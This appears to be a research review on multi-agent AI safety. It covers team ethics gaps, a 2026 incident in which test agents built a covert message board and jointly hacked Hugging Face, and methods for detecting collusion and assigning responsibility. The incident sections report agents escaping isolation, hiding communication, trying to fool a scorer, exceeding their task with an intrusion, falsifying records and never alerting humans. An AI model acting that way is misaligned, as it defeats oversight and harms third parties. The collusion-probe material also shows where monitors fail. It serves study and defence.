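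The transcripts suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. When some agents objected, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the objections never reached the agent that wrote the proposal. In one software run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it, which it did even though it had built a more balanced system itself. Simple review steps did not close the gap.

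The effect depends heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap (on a scale from 0 to 1) shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Teams of GPT models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 already scored low on its own, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

This experiment is among the closest to deployment of the controlled experiments described here, because companies already use teams of agents with assigned roles to write software and analyse data. However, the researchers chose tasks in which the more profitable answer was often the less ethical one, so the gap may be smaller or absent in ordinary office work.

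## The 2026 Hugging Face incident

Researchers set up the experiments above so that agents would interact. In July 2026, a much larger group formed among agents that OpenAI was testing, even though OpenAI had tried to keep them isolated from each other. Some of the agents found a way to leave each other messages, and together they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

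Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the intrusion. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report on August 26, the same day the independent investigation appeared.

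### From May to July

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task specifies a flaw in a program, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Some of the agents ran for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

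OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or a way to communicate, but they all used one internal service to install software packages. They left messages in its storage and exploited weaknesses in it to get online.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note in the shared storage asking for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents get onto the internet; an internal OpenAI team notices this and some of the messages |
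| June 27 | Staff trace a security alert to agents using a message board, but advise that the evaluation can continue |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent traffic crashes the service; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the board |
| July 7–8 | Evaluations resume, and agents build a new board within a day |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, using leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws |
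| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| July 19–21 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it discloses their role |

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance, although other staff had come across it twice.

### A request for help

An agent started the main board late on July 8. Its task was impossible because the flaw it had to use could not reveal the flag. It had spent hours creating folders in the shared storage to test what it could do there. It had also noticed that other agents were using the storage, so it asked them for ideas in the name of a folder. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

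This agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and others also named themselves after their tasks. The agents began each message with "zz", which put it ahead of other entries in the storage listing, then added a word such as ASK, ANSWER or URGENT and often an address for replies. Wijk and colleagues were surprised at how readily agents understood messages that gave almost no context. They suggest that the agents already shared much of the context because they ran the same or similar models on similar tasks.

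Some conventions took time to spread. One agent created a personal mailbox on July 9, but no agent used it. About five hours later, another agent independently created one because the main list had become too long. Other agents copied it, and by July 13 mailboxes held more than 19,000 entries. Unlike the letters in the naming game, which had no use outside the game, mailboxes solved a practical problem.

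The agents also came to share a mistaken belief about how they were scored. According to Greenblatt (2026), within about four hours they had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag, so they could have submitted these flags for full marks. But agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the following days trying to learn about this supposed check and fool it. That effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which could not have improved their scores.

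### Delegation and sacrifice

On the morning of July 9, a second agent with the same impossible task and a much larger computing budget found the board. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the second agent became the board's main coordinator. It reasoned that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything". While active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Agents passed parts of their assignments on to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with the coordinator.

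Agents posted HOLD or VETO messages and named an "owner" for each shared resource to avoid disrupting each other. In one case, a file vanished while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It looked up how long agents had waited in a similar case and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

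Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out. The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers, mainly from those with little computing budget left. Agents that had already seen their flag by a forbidden route were also candidates, since they expected to fail anyway. One recruiter urged a reluctant agent to keep its promise because the result would save "hundreds". Another agent still had a very large budget but agreed after concluding that its prospects were close to zero.

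These experiments produced information that no agent could have obtained alone. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot observe how the answer is scored. One volunteer, however, left the others a partial record of the scoring. The agent that had first proposed this kind of experiment cancelled its own shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high. An early volunteer in a different experiment announced a test and never posted again, and the others warned against repeating the test.

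The agents judged that they were giving up little in many of these sacrifices. But they also routinely shared tools and findings that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents using others' work without contributing.

### How the attack spread

Agents first mentioned Hugging Face as a possible source of records from other evaluation runs. PHASEONE10841 asked the board for credentials on July 9, and an agent called 38148c found some the next day. Early on July 11, 38148c found the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. An agent called MARB051 then dropped its own project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. That afternoon, JAN183411 was the first to run commands on one of the servers, and it soon became a leading coordinator of the attack.

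Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Agents that discovered the board during the attack also joined very quickly. However, these figures cover only agents that found the board, which were at most about 6% of those OpenAI launched.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to the labels, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most of these agents joined because they expected the attack to help with a problem they already had.

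### Refusals and breakdowns

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Another paused over the lack of authorisation, then resumed when an agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

A few agents refused, and OpenAI quotes some that read the board, called the activity unethical and left. In another case, an agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. An agent using the name 38148c, which had found the credentials and the first way in, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed.

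No agent alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some said that this was not their task or that they had no way to do it, but they did not look for a way to report.

The group's rules also failed regularly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a risky step, and another ignored requests to stop flooding a shared queue. On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, and 19 of them sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

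The attack slowed around 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at once. Within hours, all eleven agents that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### Why it happened

The best-supported explanation begins with the impossible tasks, the 198 of 898 (22%) for which none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that had been solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often. The effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate, because an agent that cannot solve its task keeps working and has longer to find the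 board.

The second part of the explanation is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that agents increasingly probed the systems around their tasks, which sometimes earned them reward. One agent, told to recreate a hidden program, obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. The benchmark's figures also suggest earlier cheating. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved using the intended flaw. If this is right, models must have obtained some of their earlier correct answers in other ways.

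OpenAI also says that agents adopted goals from one another. The agent that resumed after a "GO" message is a clear example, but it is harder to tell how much the group changed its members overall. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may therefore have been unusually open to what they found there. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues compared similar agents with and without access to the board. Doing so would help separate the group's influence from the agents' existing tendency to cheat.

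The agents' communication is the hardest part to explain. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and it believes that some models generalised this habit to settings where the tool was switched off. Typically, during training, one agent wrote a note to shared storage as a memory aid or a test, and another found it and inferred that the storage could carry messages, much as one termite's deposit prompts the next.

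OpenAI reports that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one training run, while the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat. This shows that the behaviour got worse during training, but not that multi-agent training started it. The model also trained while the first message board existed, so agents may have learned directly that using a board led to higher rewards. OpenAI says that training reinforced the behaviour once it had appeared.

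A better test would be to retrain the model without the multi-agent tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants experiments like this, in which developers remove parts of the training data and observe what changes. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on a small scale when they retrained the corridor robots. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and they could not run the internal model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

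In one relevant experiment, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and surrounding software used in its public products, and the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. The test conditions therefore strongly affected the model's behaviour, whatever it had learned in training.

### Reconstructing who did what

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from a copy of the board, which had about 1.2 million entries, and from transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought (the text the agents produced while reasoning). Most of the board's entries were fragments of files. After grouping the fragments, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files.

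On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later learned that this set covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had interacted with the main board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. From the larger set, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", which they had assumed was a stage of some project, was an agent's name, usually the coordinator's.

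To check how complete the new set was, they drew 100 messages at random and had an AI system look for the author of each. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely agent behind six more, but could not trace the remaining message. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their transcripts cover the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since one failure in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%. Many transcripts also had gaps, so the set contained only a little over 90% of the activity itself.

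The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had checked a clock. In tests, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but estimates could be off by hours where agents rarely checked a clock. These errors matter for any claim about which agent did something first.

The investigators could not read all this material in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they missed data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had misled them deliberately. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation"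 and concluded that there is no good way yet to understand or oversee what such swarms are doing.

Other gaps came from the agents and from OpenAI. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. All the known cases were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot. Some agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI agreed the questions with the investigators but chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the agents' later break-in to its own systems. It also withheld some details to protect its intellectual property. Platformer notes that OpenAI gave outsiders access voluntarily.

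### Can one agent be called the author?

Before the reports appeared, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that an outsider had asked whether the "top-level agent" had known about the hacking. The outsider assumed a hierarchy like that of an orchestrator and its subagents. OpenAI had launched these agents to work separately, and the hierarchy they later built had no agent permanently at the top.

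Several agents have some claim to authorship of the attack. PHASEONE10841 founded the main board and first asked for Hugging Face credentials, but did not organise the attack. The agent that took over its notes coordinated the most work early on, but its share of assignments had fallen to about 5% by July 11, and it was not a leading organiser of the attack either. 38148c found the credentials and the first way in, MARB051 redirected the attention of the agents on the board, and JAN183411 coordinated much of what followed.

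Removing any one of these agents might have changed little. A board would probably still have existed without PHASEONE10841, since other agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier. 38148c may have been harder to replace, although another agent found a separate way to extract data from Hugging Face later the same day. These are guesses, because nobody has rerun the events with one agent missing.

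The nearest thing to such a test came in early July, when OpenAI erased the first board without recognising its importance. New agents built another within a day of the evaluations resuming. The wipe removed every message but didn't change the model's parameters, so the model kept any habits it had learned while the first board existed.

Anderson suggests that the swarm itself could count as an agent, one that behaved worse than its members would have alone. This may be the closest real case to what Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency. Treating the swarm as a single agent that wanted to fool the scorer helps predict which projects it took up and explain why it lost interest in some of them, but does not predict the ignored pause requests, the vetoes or the agents that left.

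The coordinated behaviour can therefore be traced to what the agents had in common. Nearly all of them ran the same model under the same test conditions, and OpenAI had chosen both.

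## Detecting that a group is coordinating

OpenAI's agents left more than a million entries on a message board, so nobody had to ask whether they were working together. Often an investigator has only the agents' behaviour. Suppose two delivery robots from different suppliers both take the east corridor every afternoon. A notice may have told all robots to avoid the west corridor, which would be a common cause. Each robot may have learned separately that the east corridor is quicker. Or one robot may be following the other. The three explanations predict different results when someone intervenes:

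| Test | Notice to all robots | Separate learning | One follows the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the notice | Both may change route | No change | No change |
| Send each robot west in turn | The other stays east | The other stays east | The follower goes west when its leader does |
| Replace each robot in turn with a newcomer | The other stays east | The other stays east | The follower may follow the newcomer or lose its habit |

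An investigator who can only watch has to rely on statistics, which separate these explanations less well.

### Correlation and common causes

A first step is to remove the part of the agents' behaviour that visible circumstances explain and check whether the rest is still correlated. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, applied this test to 60 language-model agents bidding in simulated auctions. The agents used 20 models from 19 developers, and each model was run with three different prompts. After accounting for the features of each order, the researchers found an average correlation of 0.053 between agents running the same model and 0.0001 between agents running different models. Sharing a model can therefore produce a small correlation that the circumstances do not explain.

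Real markets can contain much stronger links. Xu and colleagues also analysed 24 days of auctions in which 39 bidders competed to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Even pairs of bidders that they treated as honest were closely correlated. To keep its false-alarm rate at 5%, a screen would have to ignore correlations below 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how the data were cleaned. A longer record would not lower this threshold, because the links are real and not sampling noise. Some of the links have a lawful explanation, since one operator can bid under several identities. The researchers traced 40 identities to 23 operators and suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to detect conspiracies.

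### Information that only the pair contains

Mutual information, the measure of signalling introduced earlier, can also show how much agents' choices reveal about a joint outcome. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin. The outcome Y is 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Each of the four combinations has a probability of ¼. For agent 1's choice X₁ alone,

I(X₁; Y) = 4 × ¼ × log₂[¼ / (½ × ½)] = 0 bits.

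The same holds for agent 2. For both choices together,

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 4 × ¼ × log₂[¼ / (¼ × ½)] = 1 bit.

Either choice alone reveals nothing about the outcome, while the two together fix it. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a way to split such information into four parts: what only agent 1 provides (U₁), what only agent 2 provides (U₂), what each provides by itself (redundancy, R) and what only the pair provides (synergy, S):

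I(X₁; Y) = U₁ + R
I(X₂; Y) = U₂ + R
I(X₁, X₂; Y) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

In the coin example the first two lines equal 0, so the whole bit is synergy. If both agents instead copied a single coin and the outcome was that coin, each agent would provide 1 bit alone, and the pair would still provide only 1. Researchers commonly set R to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which here makes the whole bit redundant. They need a rule like this because the three equations have four unknowns, and different rules can give different answers. The full calculation becomes intractable with six or more agents.

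Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergy about outcomes that matter to the task. Checking agents one at a time would miss synergy. But synergy does not prove that the agents coordinated. In the example above, the two agents tossed separate coins, and the synergy came from the rule that combined their choices.

Agents can also coordinate perfectly without their actions showing any mutual information. If two robots in a corridor always pass on the right, neither one's behaviour varies, so watching one tells an observer nothing more about the other. The dependence appears only when training runs are compared. In Claus and Boutilier's matching game, each convention arose in about half the runs, so across runs one agent's choice gave about 1 bit of information about its partner's.

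### Testing groups of language-model agents

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied these measures to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposed a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the size of their group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they do better if they respond differently from one another.

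One test asked whether the group's error V predicts its own next value better than the agents' separate guesses Xₖ do:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

A positive result points to synergy. Redundancy can hide synergy, because the sum counts information shared among agents more than once. A second test measured synergy directly for every pair of agents.

Such measures tend to come out too high in short records, so Riedl compared the results with two kinds of scrambled data. One shuffled the agents' identities, which destroys any stable roles. The other shifted the agents' guesses in time, which keeps each agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others.

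Across 600 groups, both tests showed more synergy than chance would explain. However, on the first test only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than would pass by chance. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so an investigator with a single suspicious group could not rely on this test.

Some groups had prompts with plain instructions, some had prompts that gave each agent a persona, and some had prompts that added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. The guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error only with that last instruction, and even then no better than the best pair among the three. The three kinds of group solved the task about equally often. Riedl found similar synergy with three other large models, but the smallest model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, largely failed to develop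 it. All of these results come from one game that rewards agents for being different.

None of these measures shows whether coordination is harmful. *Colosseum* (2026) addresses this by measuring how far a group falls short of the objective its designers set. It examines messages and actions together, because agents may discuss one thing and do another.

### Changing an action, a message or a partner

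An intervention can rule out a common cause more directly. If changing one agent's action changes another's while everything else stays the same, the second agent is responding to the first. The tests of listening described earlier apply the same method to messages. A response is not necessarily suspicious, because competing sellers also react to each other's prices. Economists still dispute whether the price wars between Q-learning programs amount to punishment.

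In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) give a strict definition of collusion, under which agents collude only if removing some communication would have stopped them from acting harmfully. Investigators often cannot rerun events to check this, so in practice the researchers use a weaker definition, which requires only that the agents communicated and then acted harmfully.

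In re-matching, an investigator instead changes the partner, taking agents from separate training runs, switching off their learning and pairing them with agents they did not train with. Their joint behaviour should survive if it came from each agent's individual strategy, and collapse if it was a convention between particular partners. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that pricing programs adapted so closely to their training rivals that they could not keep prices high with others.

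When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched programs in the test described earlier, most of the price premium disappeared, and so did the familiar drop and recovery after a forced price change.

The result depends on what the agents can observe. When Eschenbaum and colleagues restricted programs to setting prices based on their own previous price, high prices carried over to new partners in some settings. Those programs could not react to a rival's price, so behaviour that persists after a change of partner need not involve any response to the partner.

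Re-matching also cannot remove a cause of coordination that the new partner shares. If every agent runs the same language model, a new partner has the same tendencies, so the investigator would have to substitute a different model.

### Auditing a map of pricing decisions

An investigator can test frozen pricing programs in every possible situation. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose recording what each program would charge after every combination of previous prices. Each combination becomes a point in a graph, with an arrow to the combination that would follow it. From any starting point, the arrows eventually lead to prices that stay fixed or repeat in a cycle.

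With two sellers and three possible prices, the map has nine points. In one competitive equilibrium, all nine lead directly to the point where both sellers charge the low price. In one collusive equilibrium, prices settle at a higher point. Seven of the other eight points lead first to the low-price point, which acts as a punishment and is a bottleneck on the way back to the higher point.

The researchers used the 101 known equilibria of this small game to choose their measures, then applied them to 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices each. They compared each measure with the profit gain that Calvano and colleagues used.

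| Measure of the map | Correlation with profit gain |
|---|---|
| Number of points whose path runs through the busiest bottleneck | +0.67 |
| Number of arrows leading directly into the final prices | −0.67 |
| Average number of steps to the final prices | +0.57 |

These figures are correlations, not accuracy rates. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for about 45% of the variation in profits, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn give no cutoff for calling a pair collusive. The correlations had the same signs for a second learning algorithm.

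The audit can also produce both false positives and false negatives. Among 500 re-matched pairs, most of which priced competitively, the busiest bottleneck still lay on the paths from an average of 89 out of a possible 224 points. These bottlenecks remained from the programs' learning with other partners. Of the 28 equilibria that the method classed as competitive, 27 contained a hidden collusive strategy, in which sellers keep prices high until someone undercuts and then charge the low price forever. The researchers say that Q-learning rarely produces such strategies.

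An authority would need to query every seller's current program and know which past prices and other variables each program uses. It would not need source code, training data, sales figures or estimates of the competitive price. It would also have to verify that sellers use the programs they submit. The method does not cover programs that keep learning or choose prices at random.

The number of queries also grows quickly with the number of sellers and the length of their memory. Two sellers with 15 possible prices each and a memory of one period have 225 combinations, while four such sellers with a memory of two periods have about 2.6 billion. Eschenbaum and Meylahn write that their screen "is not a finding of collusion" and suggest using it to choose cases for closer study.

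### Looking inside the models

Language-model agents can face far too many situations to map in this way, but a developer can examine their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Rose and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers) to distinguish the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. Their training data came from 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents voted on a decision. They ran each scenario once with all four agents honest and once with some instructed to collude through a private channel.

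The probe gives each agent a score, and the researchers combine the scores for the group. One method subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. A large gap suggests that two agents are colluding. For example, scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would give a gap of 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.

They report results as AUROC, the probability that a random collusive run scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For all four models tested, the probes reached 1.00 on committee scenarios from subject areas left out of training.

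Without retraining, the best method for each model also reached 0.99 to 1.00 on a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and signalled to another through ordinary table talk. By contrast, a language model told to look for suspicious behaviour in the conversation flagged every run, including all the honest ones, according to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*

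The probes did worse in 72 runs of more varied tasks, such as sabotaging code reviews and manipulating stock prices. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method detected only 38% of the collusive runs. This figure is uncertain because only 36 of the runs were honest, so a single false alarm would be a rate of almost 3%.

The five detection methods did worst when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one experiment, agents approved each other's work although a bug prevented them from checking it properly. The methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73. It is unclear whether the agents were colluding or just showing poor judgement.

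*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) offers an explanation: the probes seem to detect mainly that an agent has been told to collude. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that were told to collude but refused. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers as examples of honest agents scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the agents' input. Removing it also gives the probe unfamiliar data, which may explain part of the fall.

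That could be useful if a hacker had secretly given the instruction, but much less useful for detecting coordination that nobody asked for. To isolate the agents' own decisions, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices separated agents that joined from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.98 in new scenarios. When used as a general alarm for collusion, the best version of the probe caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

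All these methods require access to the models' activations. An outside investigator therefore cannot use them on a closed model without the developer's help.

### When collusion is rare

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but most groups of agents are presumably honest. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 groups and 100 of them are colluding. The detection rates that Mohsin and Rahman measured for the probe trained on agents' choices would give these results:

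| False-alarm rate | Colluding groups caught | Honest groups flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 999 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 24 | 100 | 19% |

The stricter setting makes each alarm more credible but misses three-quarters of the colluding groups.

The false-alarm rate can also change when the agents' task changes. Mohsin and Rahman set the threshold of their refuser-trained probe to give 1% false alarms on one task, but the same threshold gave 2.5% or 4% on another. At 4%, the company would flag about 4,000 honest groups. Recalibrating on honest examples of the new task can fix this, but confirming a rate as low as 0.1% takes thousands of examples.

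Checking a group repeatedly creates more chances for a false alarm. To address this, Rose and colleagues describe a monitor that keeps a score, starting at 1, and multiplies it by a new number after each check. If that number averages no more than 1 for honest agents, whatever happened before, the chance that an honest group's score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this at scale.

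A second test could remove many of the remaining false alarms. If it cleared 99% of the 999 honest groups and confirmed 80% of the 45 colluding ones, about 36 of the 46 alarms left would be real. This works only if the two tests have different errors. The same instruction might cause errors in another probe, whereas rerunning the group with altered messages would test whether the agents were responding to each other.

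## Tracing an outcome to agents and to people

Evidence that agents acted together does not show how much each contributed to the result. Suppose three delivery robots share a charging room in a clinic, where the fuse blows if two or more charge at once. All three plug in at the same moment, the fuse blows, and a freezer full of vaccines warms up. Depending on which of three standard methods is used, each robot's share in the outcome is zero, a third or a half.

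### Three robots and a fuse

In the but-for test, the simplest form of the counterfactual test described earlier, an action is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If any one robot had stayed unplugged, the other two would still have blown the fuse, so no single robot's action passes the test. The same was true of the two robots that blocked the fire exit. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, also apply the test to sets of actions and keep the smallest sets that pass. Each pair of robots is then a but-for cause, because the fuse would have held if both had stayed unplugged. This attributes the blown fuse to the robots as a group without assigning each robot a share.

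The Shapley value does divide the outcome. It adds the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the change it makes on arrival:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of agents, S runs over the groups that exclude agent i, and v(S) is 1 if group S alone would blow the fuse and 0 otherwise. The three robots can arrive in six orders, and in each the fuse blows when the second robot arrives. Each robot comes second in two of the six, so each gets ⅓.

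Chockler and Halpern proposed a different measure in *Responsibility and Blame* in 2004. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that agent. If one other robot had stayed unplugged, each remaining robot would have been decisive, so k is 1 and each robot's degree is ½. In their own example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other votes would have to change before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. These degrees are not shares, so they need not add up to 1.

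The two measures also differ in how they treat powerful agents. Suppose one robot is large and draws as much current as the two small ones together, so it can blow the fuse alone.

| Method | Three equal robots | One large robot and two small ones |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test on single robots | None is a cause | None is a cause |
| Shapley value | ⅓ each | ⅔ for the large one, ⅙ for each small one |
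| Degree of responsibility | ½ each | ½ each |

The fuse would have survived only if the large robot and at least one of the small ones had stayed unplugged. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, use an example with this structure to show that the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest group an agent belongs to. It therefore doesn't reflect that the large robot belongs to both pairs that could have saved the fuse, while each small robot belongs to only one. They add that the degree is meant for comparing different situations, while their Shapley-based value compares agents within one. A clinic that wants to split a bill therefore needs something like the Shapley value. An engineer who wants to know whether one robot could have prevented the failure would do better with the degree, which Chockler and Halpern also suggest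 as a measure of fault tolerance.

Both methods depend on a correct account of events. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Both throws count as causes in a model that includes only who threw, but Billy's does not if the model also includes whose rock hit. Similarly, a robot that plugged in a second after the fuse blew did not cause the failure, but no one can tell that from a log without reliable times.

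Computing the answer can also be hard. An exact Shapley value for 20 agents requires the outcome for about a million groups. Nearly all of those groups never acted alone, so an investigator needs a simulator or a very good model to estimate their outcomes. Chockler and Halpern report that even deciding whether one event caused another is NP-complete when every variable has two values, so no known method is fast in all cases.

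### When agents react to one another

Each robot made a single choice. In a longer episode, changing an early action also changes what the other agents observe and do later. Triantafyllou and colleagues handle this by rewriting a Dec-POMDP, the model of a team with private observations, as a set of equations. Each new state is a fixed function of the previous state S, the previous actions A and a random input U:

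Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Uₜ)

Observations and actions get similar equations. To find out what would have happened, an investigator keeps every random input as it was, changes one action and runs the equations forward.

Different equations can fit the same data. Suppose a door opens for half of all robots that push it. The door may be unlocked half the time, in which case if it opened for one robot, it would have opened for any other at that moment. Or each push may succeed or fail independently, in which case another robot might have failed. Records of single pushes fit both explanations, so the investigator has to assume one of them.

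Agents' reactions to one another are also a problem for the usual definitions of a cause. In one of the paper's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. A leading definition by Halpern and Pearl counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the wine had still been poisoned, even though the assassin would have switched to the water.

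Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore start from the smallest sets of actions that pass the but-for test and split each set into a cause and background conditions. An action counts as part of the cause only if the agent that took it would have had the same information in the altered episode. In the bodyguard's case, only the poisoning is a cause.

The revised measures also close a loophole in the degree of responsibility. Suppose an assassin poisons the water at the first opportunity, but would have done so at the second if the first attempt had not happened. Preventing the poisoning would take a change at both opportunities, so the original measure lowers the assassin's responsibility to ½. Having a backup plan should not reduce responsibility, and under the revised measures the degree stays at 1.

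The researchers tested these definitions on a card game with two players per team. In one five-round game that ended 0–0, they found 19 combinations of causes, alternative moves and background conditions that would have turned the draw into a win. Across larger sets of games, they applied their own criteria to the older definitions. The largest resulting changes in the players' total responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. The experiment shows that the choice of definition matters, but it can't establish which one is right.

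The method assumes that the investigator has every agent's policy and all the random inputs. It also checked every combination of up to four actions. There are 385 such combinations for ten actions and more than 41 billion for 1,000, before counting the alternatives for each action. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces this exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising combinations.

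### Blocked paths and sampled groups

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, avoid searching for causes of a whole episode. They measure how much agents on a grid restrict one another's next move. Leaving out a small technical constant, the influence of a group G on agent j is

(n′ − n) / n′

where n is the number of moves open to agent j, and n′ is the number it would have had if the group had behaved as expected. In their simulations, the expected behaviour is standing still. If a pedestrian has eight safe moves and would otherwise have had ten, the group's influence is 0.2.

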